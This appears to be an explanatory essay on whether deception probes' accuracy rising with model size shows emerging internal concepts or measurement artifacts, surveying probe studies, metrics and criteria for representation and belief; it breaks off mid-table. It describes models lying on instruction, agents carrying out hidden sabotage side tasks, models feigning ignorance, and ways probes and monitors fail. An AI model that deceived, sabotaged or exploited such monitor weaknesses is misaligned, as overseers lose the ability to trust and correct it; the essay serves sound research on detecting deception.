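# Telling concept emergence from probe artifacts when detector accuracy rises with model size

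## What a probe measures and why its score may rise with model size

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of what the network is reading or writing. In AI safety, that property is often deception. A deception probe takes the activations a language model computes while processing a response and scores how likely the response is to be a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, list auditing, monitoring and after-the-fact investigation as uses for such a detector. They also found that probes perform better on more capable models, as have several other groups.

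A rise like this has two possible explanations. Larger models may carry an internal state that tracks deception itself, which smaller models lack or carry only weakly (concept emergence). Or something in the data, the labels or the measurement may raise the score even though larger models represent deception no better than smaller ones (a probe artifact). Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what goes into the score.

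### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

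$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

An activation, in the sense that matters here, is the value of $h_\ell$ at one token.

Layers only add to the sum, so whatever an early layer puts into it stays there until a later layer cancels it. The probe's input, such as the activation at the last token of a false statement, can therefore hold the identity of that token, the topic, the tone, traces of the instructions in the prompt and perhaps something about whether the model takes the statement to be true. This vector is also longer in bigger models, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

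### Training and testing a linear probe

The simplest and most common kind of probe is linear. It computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation $h$, $b$ is a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along that direction.

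To train the probe, a researcher runs the language model over examples with known labels, stores the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until lies tend to score high and honest statements low. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, gives a typical recipe. It labels falsehoods $y_i = +1$ and the rest $y_i = -1$, and minimises the logistic loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right),$$

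which is small when $w \cdot h + b$ is large and positive for falsehoods and large and negative for everything else. The study fits one such probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, after dividing the activations by their typical size at that layer. The language model stays frozen throughout, and only the probe's own parameters change.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without influencing it. The comparison works well for a single model but is weaker across models, because a new probe has to be fitted to each one. Cooney and colleagues, for instance, train a separate probe for every model they test. A higher score may therefore mean that the model has changed or that the probe was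 fitted better.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit its training examples by chance. If the activation has more entries than there are training examples, some choice of $w$ and $b$ will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even when the labels are random. Researchers therefore report the score on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's result is meaningless if it only reflects overfitting, and they suggest using fewer features. Held-out scores can reveal that a probe has memorised individual examples, but not that it relies on a cue shared by the training and test sets. If the lies are shorter than the honest answers in both sets, a probe that detects length will still score well.

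A probe's reported score depends on many choices, as the probe that Cooney and colleagues adapt from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows. Its training data combine system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that call for honesty or deception with statements of fact, each cut off five words before its end. The probe trains on the last five tokens of these shortened statements, at a single layer. At test time, it averages its score over all response tokens except those in the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues choose the layer and classifier type using separate validation data, and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary responses from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers.

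### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Most studies of deception probes report one of two metrics, and one can rise when the other does not. Suppose a probe gives four lies scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The example has 16 pairs of one lie and one honest answer, and the lie scores higher in 13, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

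Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four lies (a true positive rate of 0.75) and passes three of the four honest answers (a true negative rate of 0.75), so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. Plain accuracy is also 0.75 because the classes are equal in size. With 95 honest answers and 5 lies, however, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

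Halving all eight scores leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.81. But no score now reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags nothing and balanced accuracy falls to chance. Balanced accuracy could therefore rise with model size just because the larger models' scores happen to fall on the right side of the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model, which guards against the crudest form of this problem, but a threshold that suits everyday responses may not suit a test set of lies.

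AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it can be high for a detector that is of little use at any tolerable false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

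The runs behind the 0.979 AUROC came from Google's Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of the transcripts. The probe had no access to the internal state of the model that did the falsifying, so any signal it used was available to a reader of the transcript. A very high AUROC therefore doesn't require access to the deceiver's own activations.

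### Probing for grammar, and the doubts that followed

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) faced this problem of interpretation about a decade ago, with grammar instead of deception. The first probing studies, in 2015, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether a neural translation system with no explicit grammar built in learned the syntax of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, asked a similar question about vectors that represent whole sentences. Their premise was that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode the property in a useful way. Researchers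 soon relied on the converse too, taking a successful classifier as a sign that the model had learned the property.

Adi and colleagues' results show why it is risky to infer from a probe's success that a representation encodes the property being tested. One of their methods represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, which is the same whatever order the words come in. Yet a probe given this average and two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The probe probably learned that some words tend to come before others in ordinary English. In later terms, this is a surface correlate, a feature that goes with the label but isn't the property in question. A probe could also predict sentence length from the average with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%, largely because averaging more words tends to produce a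 vector with a smaller norm.

The same study plotted probe accuracy against the length of the sentence vector, from 100 to 1,000 entries, much as today's scaling curves plot a detector's score against model size. For a recurrent network, which takes in words one at a time, accuracy on word order improved with vector length and reached 91% at 1,000 entries. But its accuracy on which words the sentence contained peaked at 750 entries and then fell.

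Alain and Bengio gave two more reasons for care, both from image recognition. On handwritten digits, the first layers of an untrained network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do better on a network's activations than on the raw input even though the network has learned nothing. They also pointed out that a layer can't contain more information about a label than its input did, since the network computes the layer from that input. Yet in a standard image classifier with 50 layers, probe error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. The same applies to model size. Given the same texts and labels, a higher score on a larger model means that a linear classifier can more easily predict the label from the activations, which may or may not be because the model represents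 the concept.

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) begins with the lack of comparisons for judging a probe's accuracy. Whether 87.8% is high or low depends on what a probe achieves with simpler word vectors or a randomised copy of the model, and on how well a dedicated system can do when it isn't restricted to frozen activations. Hewitt and Liang had also warned that accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model, and proposed control tasks with random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise.

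Researchers disagreed about which probe to use. Many preferred linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to compute the property itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Belinkov notes that a few studies found the same ranking of representations with simple and complex probes, but that the ranking can flip once the score accounts for memorisation. This matters here because "the large model beats the small one" is also a ranking of representations.

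Belinkov regards the gap between correlation and causation as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the model uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, but their probes could still recover it. Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by altering the activations and observing the output, though early experiments had mixed results.

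The survey's less-discussed point about datasets and tasks bears directly on scaling curves. A probe learns from a finite dataset that imperfectly represents a concept such as "grammar" or "deception". The models also differ in their training data, so comparing two of them mixes the effect of model design with the effect of training data. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that relative claims about how extractable a property is can hold if the controls are good.

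### From 0.70 to 0.95

Take a deception probe that has an AUROC of 0.70 on a small model and 0.95 on a large one. The figures are invented, but the pattern is not: Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, report chance accuracy on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% on models above 7 billion. *What changed between the two models?*

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) attributes its rising curve to larger models having internal representations "more amenable to deception detection". This is a claim about extractability, and a rise from 0.70 to 0.95 supports it, at least for the dataset used. The rise is much weaker evidence that the larger model represents deception, because several other things usually change along with the model. The larger model may follow an instruction to lie more reliably, which makes the labels cleaner.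 If each model writes its own responses, the larger model's lies may differ from its honest answers in length or style in a way that the smaller model's do not. The larger model's activations have more entries, and it often has more layers from which the researcher can pick the best. Any of these could raise the score even if the model has no internal state that tracks deception.

The small model's 0.70 is ambiguous as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says it is improper to conclude that a property is absent because a probe for it scores low. The small model may represent deception in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or at a layer that nobody probed. So even if the large model does have the concept, the curve alone can't show that the small one lacked it.

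## Published results on detector accuracy and model size

Not every published curve rises, and the curves are messier than a jump from 0.70 to 0.95, partly because the studies plot different things. The horizontal axis may be parameter count or a measure of general capability. The detector may score a short written argument or a single step in a long run by an AI agent.

### Scores against parameter count

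Boxo and colleagues tested four ordinary Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 versions (1.5 and 7 billion) that DeepSeek had trained further for step-by-step reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. An evaluator model filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, and the team trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each remaining argument.

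Accuracy rose unevenly with model size. It stayed at about 0.8 between 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 0.9. Extra training at a fixed size therefore raised the probe's accuracy more than doubling the size did.

The team also estimated how many separate directions carry the signal. They trained a probe with weights $w$, removed its direction from every activation,

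$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion model and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B, and they describe all of these as encoding deception. I.e., on their reading, larger models represent deception more richly.

The procedure can't establish that the directions it counts represent deception, because it removes whatever predicts the label. If false arguments tend to be vaguer than true ones, it will count the directions for vagueness too. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which leave more directions to find. Boxo and colleagues name vector length as a key factor in the probes' success, which offers an alternative to the explanation that the concept emerges with scale. They also concede that asking a model to argue for a wrong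 answer may not capture true deception, since their prompts largely produced the behavior.

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) cover a much wider range, with 12 models from 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.81. The largest model is about 350 times the size of the smallest, or about two and a half tenfold steps, so the line rises by only about 0.13 across the whole range. Size leaves about a third of the variance in AUROC between models unexplained ($1 - 0.81^2 \approx 0.34$).

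*Telling FIBS* extends the question to AI agents, testing five Qwen 3.5 models (2 to 397 billion parameters), three Nemotron 3 models from NVIDIA (30 to 550 billion) and Kimi K3. Each model worked through 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of sabotage by agents. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, and in half of the runs it was also told to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The AUROC measures how well this difference separates steps taken after the side task began from innocent steps.

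The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear classifiers to a small transformer. Every kind scored far lower on the smallest model in each family than on the largest, where most exceeded 0.90. The study included no smaller version of Kimi K3, on which the linear probe reached 0.89 and the two probes that read many tokens and layers together reached 0.98.

The curve looks different at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. One of those two many-token probes, which works from the averages and covariances of the activations, caught the following share of steps in the Qwen family:

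| Qwen 3.5 model | 2B | 9B | 27B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-task steps caught | 14% | 46% | 75% | 71% | 73% |

The rise ends by 27 billion parameters. For the small-transformer probe, the share fell from 75% on the 122-billion-parameter model to 50% on the 397-billion-parameter model.

The 2-billion-parameter model's score is also less reliable than it looks. Changing the wording of the inserted question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on that model, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. The 2-billion model also began the side task in only 66 of its 206 side-task runs, so its score comes from a smaller and different set of steps.

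Model size can mean either total parameters or the parameters used for each token, and the two differ for several of these models. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Its total size is close to Qwen 27B's, yet the covariance probe detected 3% of its side-task steps, compared with 75% for Qwen 27B. If models are compared by active parameters instead, Nemotron is among the smallest, where a score that low is not unusual.

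The paper's main conclusion is that probes should stay useful as monitors of future models, since they improved with scale. Its design supports this better than it would support a claim about representation. The side-task actions are visible in the transcript, so a larger model may give the probe a clearer signal just because it follows long transcripts better. In other tests, the visible text does not settle the label. In one of these, a hint pushes the model to change an exam answer. The small-transformer probe scored near the ceiling on this test from Qwen 9B upward and did worst on the two models with the fewest active parameters. This again looks more like a jump at small sizes than a steady rise.

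### Scores against general capability

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, but they plotted scores against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 examples. It pairs trivia questions with 64 system prompts that call for honesty and 64 that call for lying. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which is some evidence that the model knew the answer it later denied.

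They ran four detectors:

- the probe trained on shortened statements of fact
- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which asks the model whether it just lied and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt.

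All four detectors improved with model capability. The Spearman correlations between the models' ranking on the capability index and their ranking by detector score ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The per-model scores give correlations of about 0.52 and 0.54 for the two activation probes, 0.41 for the unrelated-questions classifier, and 0.71 for the judge, which has no access to activations.

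So the strongest trend in the study can't come from the judge reading internal representations. Part of it probably comes from how much the models write down. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.60 on the two Gemma 3 models, all older models that don't produce a separate reasoning trace. It was 0.85 or more on nearly all the others. This shows that lies can become easier to detect with capability for reasons visible in the text, though it doesn't show that the probes' accuracy rises for the same reasons.

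A capability index also mixes size with everything else that makes newer models better. Some of the balanced accuracies from the study show how much this matters:

| Model | Index | Facts probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
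| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The facts probe scores 0.25 higher on Qwen 3.5 4B than on Qwen 3 4B, which is the same size. Moving from Qwen 3.5 4B to the 122-billion-parameter model, a thirtyfold increase in size, lowers the score by 0.03. These changes in score are therefore not mainly due to parameter count.

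The Gemma 4 results fit a simple account of emergence even less well. Across the four models, the facts probe rises from 0.79 to 0.95, while the Did-You-Lie probe ends at 0.68, lower than it began. If a single internal state for deception grew stronger with size, we would expect both probes to improve. The probes read different tokens, so the conflict isn't decisive, but a team that had tried only one would have reported a clean trend in one direction.

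Scores for individual models also change with the probe's training data. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the facts probe on more varied examples, its score on Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and its score on DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.85 to 0.91, reversing the two models' ranking.

The team thinks models probably encode some representation of whether they are being honest, and takes the scaling results as only "some evidence" that such representations become more accessible as models become more capable. This is again a claim about extractability, and the data fit it reasonably well. They tested scaling only on lies that a prompt asks for, and the probes did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie. They also warn that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, so they recommend the test set mainly for comparing detectors.

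### Curves that fall

Kumar (2026) tested linear probes on the Gemma 3 family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that under some conditions detection got worse as the models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. The probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.96 on clean benchmarks but performed far worse when the test data differed from the training data. Training on more varied styles restored near-perfect detection at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, and Kumar concludes that the inverse trend was an artifact of narrow training data.

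I find this the most instructive result of the group because the same reasoning applies to a rise in accuracy. If changing the training data can remove a downward curve without any change to the language models, then an upward curve from a single training set may also be due to that set.

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, studied models that feign ignorance of something they know. Their classifiers beat human evaluators at spotting concealment in smaller models but did not transfer reliably to new architectures or topics. The paper's subtitle describes larger models as "better knowledge concealers". Concealing knowledge is a different task from stating a falsehood, so this doesn't contradict the results in which lie detection accuracy rises with model size, but it does make "deception gets easier to detect with scale" too broad a summary.

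*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that undetected deception also fell with model size, from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion, for Llama models trained with a detector that catches 99% of lies. This figure describes how models behave after training under a detector's oversight, so it doesn't measure probe accuracy.

### Evaluation awareness and the moving layer

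Researchers studying evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model detects that it is being tested, have already disagreed about scaling. Their probes separate activations on test-like prompts from those on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied linear probes to 15 models from four families, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported a power law. In general form, a power law in the number of parameters $N$ is

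$$A(N) = c\,N^{\alpha},$$

which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The paper proposes to use the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models. That is a long way from the measurement, since a model could register the difference between two kinds of prompt without ever acting on it. A power law also has no ceiling, whereas an AUROC stops at 1, so a fit of this kind to AUROC must break down somewhere.

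Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. Within families, the signal's trend with model size was sometimes non-monotonic and sometimes decreasing. The clearest pattern was that, in both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer where a linear probe works best moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones.

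The two papers tested different models, so both could be right about their own. But pooling model families can create a trend that doesn't appear within any one family. For example, if one family has small models with low scores, another has large models with high scores, and scores are flat within each, a line fitted to all the points will still slope upward.

The shift in depth matters for any scaling curve measured at a fixed depth. If the signal is equally strong in two models but peaks 80% of the way through the small one and 30% of the way through the large one, a probe at 80% depth will show accuracy falling with size and a probe at 30% will show it rising, even though the strength of the signal hasn't changed.

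It is less clear why the peak shifts to earlier layers in larger models. In these models, earlier layers may already represent that a prompt is a test. But early layers are closest to the raw words, and test prompts tend to look different from everyday ones, so an early peak could also mean that the probe relies on format.

The deception studies are only partly exposed to this problem. Cooney and colleagues pick a layer for each model, and *Telling FIBS* reads six layers, so it would miss only a very early peak. Boxo and colleagues, who used the same Qwen 2.5 family as Manek, found that deception probes performed best about two-thirds of the way through the model at every size. The drift toward early layers may therefore be specific to evaluation awareness, or to the prompts researchers use to test for it.

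### The results side by side

The studies use different metrics and axes, so their slopes can't be averaged into a single rate of improvement.

| Study | Models | What the detector scores | Horizontal axis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | 6, from 1.5B to 14B | Arguments for right and wrong answers | Parameters | Accuracy from chance to about 0.8; 0.9 with reasoning training |
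| Nordby and colleagues | 12, from 0.5B to 176B | Deception | Parameters | AUROC up about 0.05 per tenfold increase |
| Cooney and colleagues | 31, from 2B to 1T | Prompted lies about trivia | Capability index | Spearman correlation of 0.41 to 0.71 |
| *Telling FIBS* | 9, from 2B up | Steps in an agent's hidden side task | Parameters | AUROC far lower on the smallest models, mostly above 0.90 on the largest |
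| Kumar | Gemma 3, from 1B to 27B | Deception, including under changes of style | Parameters | Falls with size; the fall disappears with varied training data |
| *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* | 15, from 0.27B to 70B | Test prompts against ordinary use | Parameters | Power-law rise |
| Manek | 11, from three families | Test prompts against ordinary use | Parameters | No steady rise within families; best layer moves earlier |

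The deception studies also differ on where the improvement happens. Nordby and colleagues fit one slope across the whole range of model sizes. In the Qwen models that Boxo and colleagues tested, the gain comes before 7 billion parameters, and in *Telling FIBS* the share of side-task steps caught stops rising at 27 billion. If a concept appeared at some size and then stayed, one would expect detector performance to climb from near chance and then plateau. One would expect the same pattern if the smallest models couldn't follow the instructions or the transcript and all the larger ones could.

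## Stating the claim and its rival explanations

A curve that rises and then levels off fits both explanations, so it helps to say exactly what the curve is supposed to show. Belinkov found that probing papers take a good score as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms. With deception, the same vagueness means that one rising curve can be used to support four different claims.

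### Four claims

1. Some classifier can decode the label (lie or not) from the activations.
2. A simple classifier can decode it, such as a linear probe trained on few examples.
3. The decoded state tracks the model's own belief and the response's departure from it.
4. The model uses that state to produce its output.

The claims get roughly stronger down the list, although a model could use a state that no linear probe can read. A high held-out AUROC for a linear probe is direct evidence that the state can be decoded in a simple form, but it isn't yet evidence about belief or use.

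To specify what a belief-tracking state would have to track, we use the definition of a knowing falsehood in *Telling FIBS*. A response contains a knowing falsehood for a model $M$ if, given the preceding context $C$, it asserts at least one statement $s$ that the model believes is false, written $\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$. The study uses three grounds for attributing a belief: clear evidence in the context, such as a tool result; the model's answer to the same question without the pressure to lie; or training in which the model could have done well only by treating the statement as true.

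Under this definition, a lie can be factually true. Suppose a small model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" when told to lie. A probe for factual truth should score the answer as honest, while a probe for departures from belief should score it as a lie. Cooney and colleagues' test set keeps only questions that the model can answer, so it contains no such cases and can't be used to distinguish a truth probe from a belief probe.

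A linear probe's success at detecting lies is more informative when the test set includes every combination of belief and assertion. For yes-or-no questions, let $b = 1$ if the model believes the answer is yes and $a = 1$ if it says yes, with 0 otherwise. The response is a lie when $a \neq b$. No weighted sum $w_a a + w_b b$ can separate lies from honest answers. The sum would have to be above some threshold for both kinds of lie, (0,1) and (1,0), and below it for both kinds of honest answer, (0,0) and (1,1), but each pair of sums has the same total, $w_a + w_b$. So if a linear probe succeeds on all four combinations, the network must already have combined belief and assertion nonlinearly. If the correct answer in the test set is always yes, the probe can succeed by reading $a$ alone.

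Even a state that passes this test may be narrower than deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead with statements that aren't false. Probes trained on true and false statements were significantly worse at detecting this than at detecting lies.

A persona in the prompt can also make it unclear whether the model is lying. Besides changing what the model believes, the persona may start a role-play with no genuine intent behind it, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

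### Criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned three widely accepted criteria for representation into tests for neural networks.

The information criterion requires the activations to contain information about the property. A probe that succeeds on held-out examples is enough to meet it, so every deception probe with a good score passes, but so does a probe for response length.

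The use criterion requires the system to use that information for its task. To test this, a researcher changes the activation so that all plausible probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, removing information about whether a subject is singular should move a model from 99% "is" towards an even split between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, even if it made the output worse.

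Holding other properties fixed is especially hard for deception because "is lying" and "was told to lie" nearly always go together in prompted data. Harding accepts that if nobody can alter one of two correlated properties without altering the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activation can represent the property incorrectly. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should correct the classification.

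A false confession, in which a model answers honestly and then says it lied, would be a good test case for a deception probe. Cooney and colleagues discard these responses when they build the training data for their Did-You-Lie probe. If the model confessed because an internal state wrongly marked its honest answer as a lie, correcting that state should make it withdraw the confession. If the model was just agreeing with a question that expressed suspicion, the correction should have no effect on the confession.

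This criterion seems worth keeping for judging a scaling curve, because it separates the concept from its surface correlates. For example, when a long honest answer sets off a probe that relies on length, the mistake is in the probe rather than the model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the criterion out, partly on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

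*Use and usability* (2026) discusses a weaker condition than use, which is that the information must be available to other parts of the system. This condition rules out little in a transformer, because later layers can read whatever earlier layers leave in the residual stream.

### Criteria for belief

A lie detector also depends on the model having something like beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for belief representations, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

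Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on claims where we expect the model to have true beliefs. But other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts in data without negated sentences. When they added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. In scaling studies, a small model may also do badly even if it represents its beliefs well, because it has fewer true beliefs to decode.

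Coherence means the decoded beliefs are consistent across paraphrases, negations and combinations of sentences. If a model believes that Paris is in France, a deception probe should give high scores to both "Paris is not in France" and "It is false that Paris is in France".

Uniformity is the requirement that one decoding scheme work across subjects, so a probe trained on trivia should also work on medical claims. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this: the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available tools. A probe that fails on a new subject therefore doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about that subject.

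Testing whether a model uses what a probe detects is harder for belief than for grammar. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to mislead, but the two will produce different outputs. Testers therefore can't tell which change in output to look for unless they already know what the model is trying to do.

These four requirements concern belief, not lying. A model could meet them all and still have no state that marks when it is saying something it doesn't believe.

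### Does a better score mean more information?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument that in many cases rules out the claim that a larger model's activations contain more information about deception. Let $T$ be the label, $S$ the text and $R$ the activations.

1. Probing estimates the mutual information $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound, $I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$, where $H_q$ is the probe's expected loss. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound.
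2. A fixed model computes its activations from the text and adds no randomness, so $R = f(S)$.
3. Processing can't add information about a label (the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$.
4. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle one could therefore recover the text from the activations, which gives $I(T;R) \geq I(T;S)$.

Together, steps 3 and 4 give $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$. If a small and a large model process the same labelled texts, both sets of activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the text does. A higher score on the large model then means easier access to the same information. (If each model writes its own responses, the texts differ and the amounts can too.)

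The conclusion is correct, but it depends on a broad definition of information, which allows the decoder unlimited data and computing power. For example, a decoder can determine from the wording whether "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true only if it already has the relevant facts about Darnell's life. A language model supplies those facts, but under this definition it adds no information.

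Pimentel and colleagues saw the problem and urged researchers to study "ease of extraction", which they did not define. In a follow-up, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measured what a learner can extract after seeing a finite dataset $d_N$:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N).$$

Here $H_\theta$ is the expected surprisal of the true label under the learner's predictions. By this measure, processing can add information by making a pattern easier to learn. High-dimensional activations can also reduce the measured information when examples are scarce, because the learner overfits. Since the result depends on the amount of data, a proper comparison of two models requires a learning curve for each, not just a single score.

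Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured such curves for 20 models. One of their tasks was to tell true statements from false ones, like the one about Darnell. They found that probes trained on larger models' activations needed fewer labelled examples and reached lower error. A probe that reads every layer needed 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from chance to its best performance on a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. With a million examples, its error (1 − AUROC) was 0.18 on the smaller model and 0.056 on the larger.

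The argument has less force when the label depends on what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* describes two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One of them has the goal and the other doesn't, so the same denial is a lie from one and honest from the other. The label is now a function of the text and the model, $T = g(S, M)$, and the data-processing inequality only gives

$$I(T;R) \leq I(T;S,M).$$

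The right-hand side can be larger than $I(T;S)$, so activations can hold information about the label that the text lacks. For any fixed model, the label is a function of the text, but identifying that function requires inspecting or questioning the model.

In many deception datasets, the label can often be inferred from the text alone. The *Telling FIBS* training set consists of statements that contradict something established earlier in the transcript, so the text determines the label. When statements concern common knowledge, a reader can usually guess what the model believes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection competition, reports that a judge which only read transcripts almost saturated one of the two validation sets, in part by using its own knowledge as a proxy for the suspect model's. On data like these, a probe's score may rise only because the probe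 can more easily access information already in the text.

### What each explanation predicts

The alternatives to concept emergence differ in what they say improves with model size, so they predict different observations.

| Explanation | What improves with size | What one should observe |
|---|---|---|
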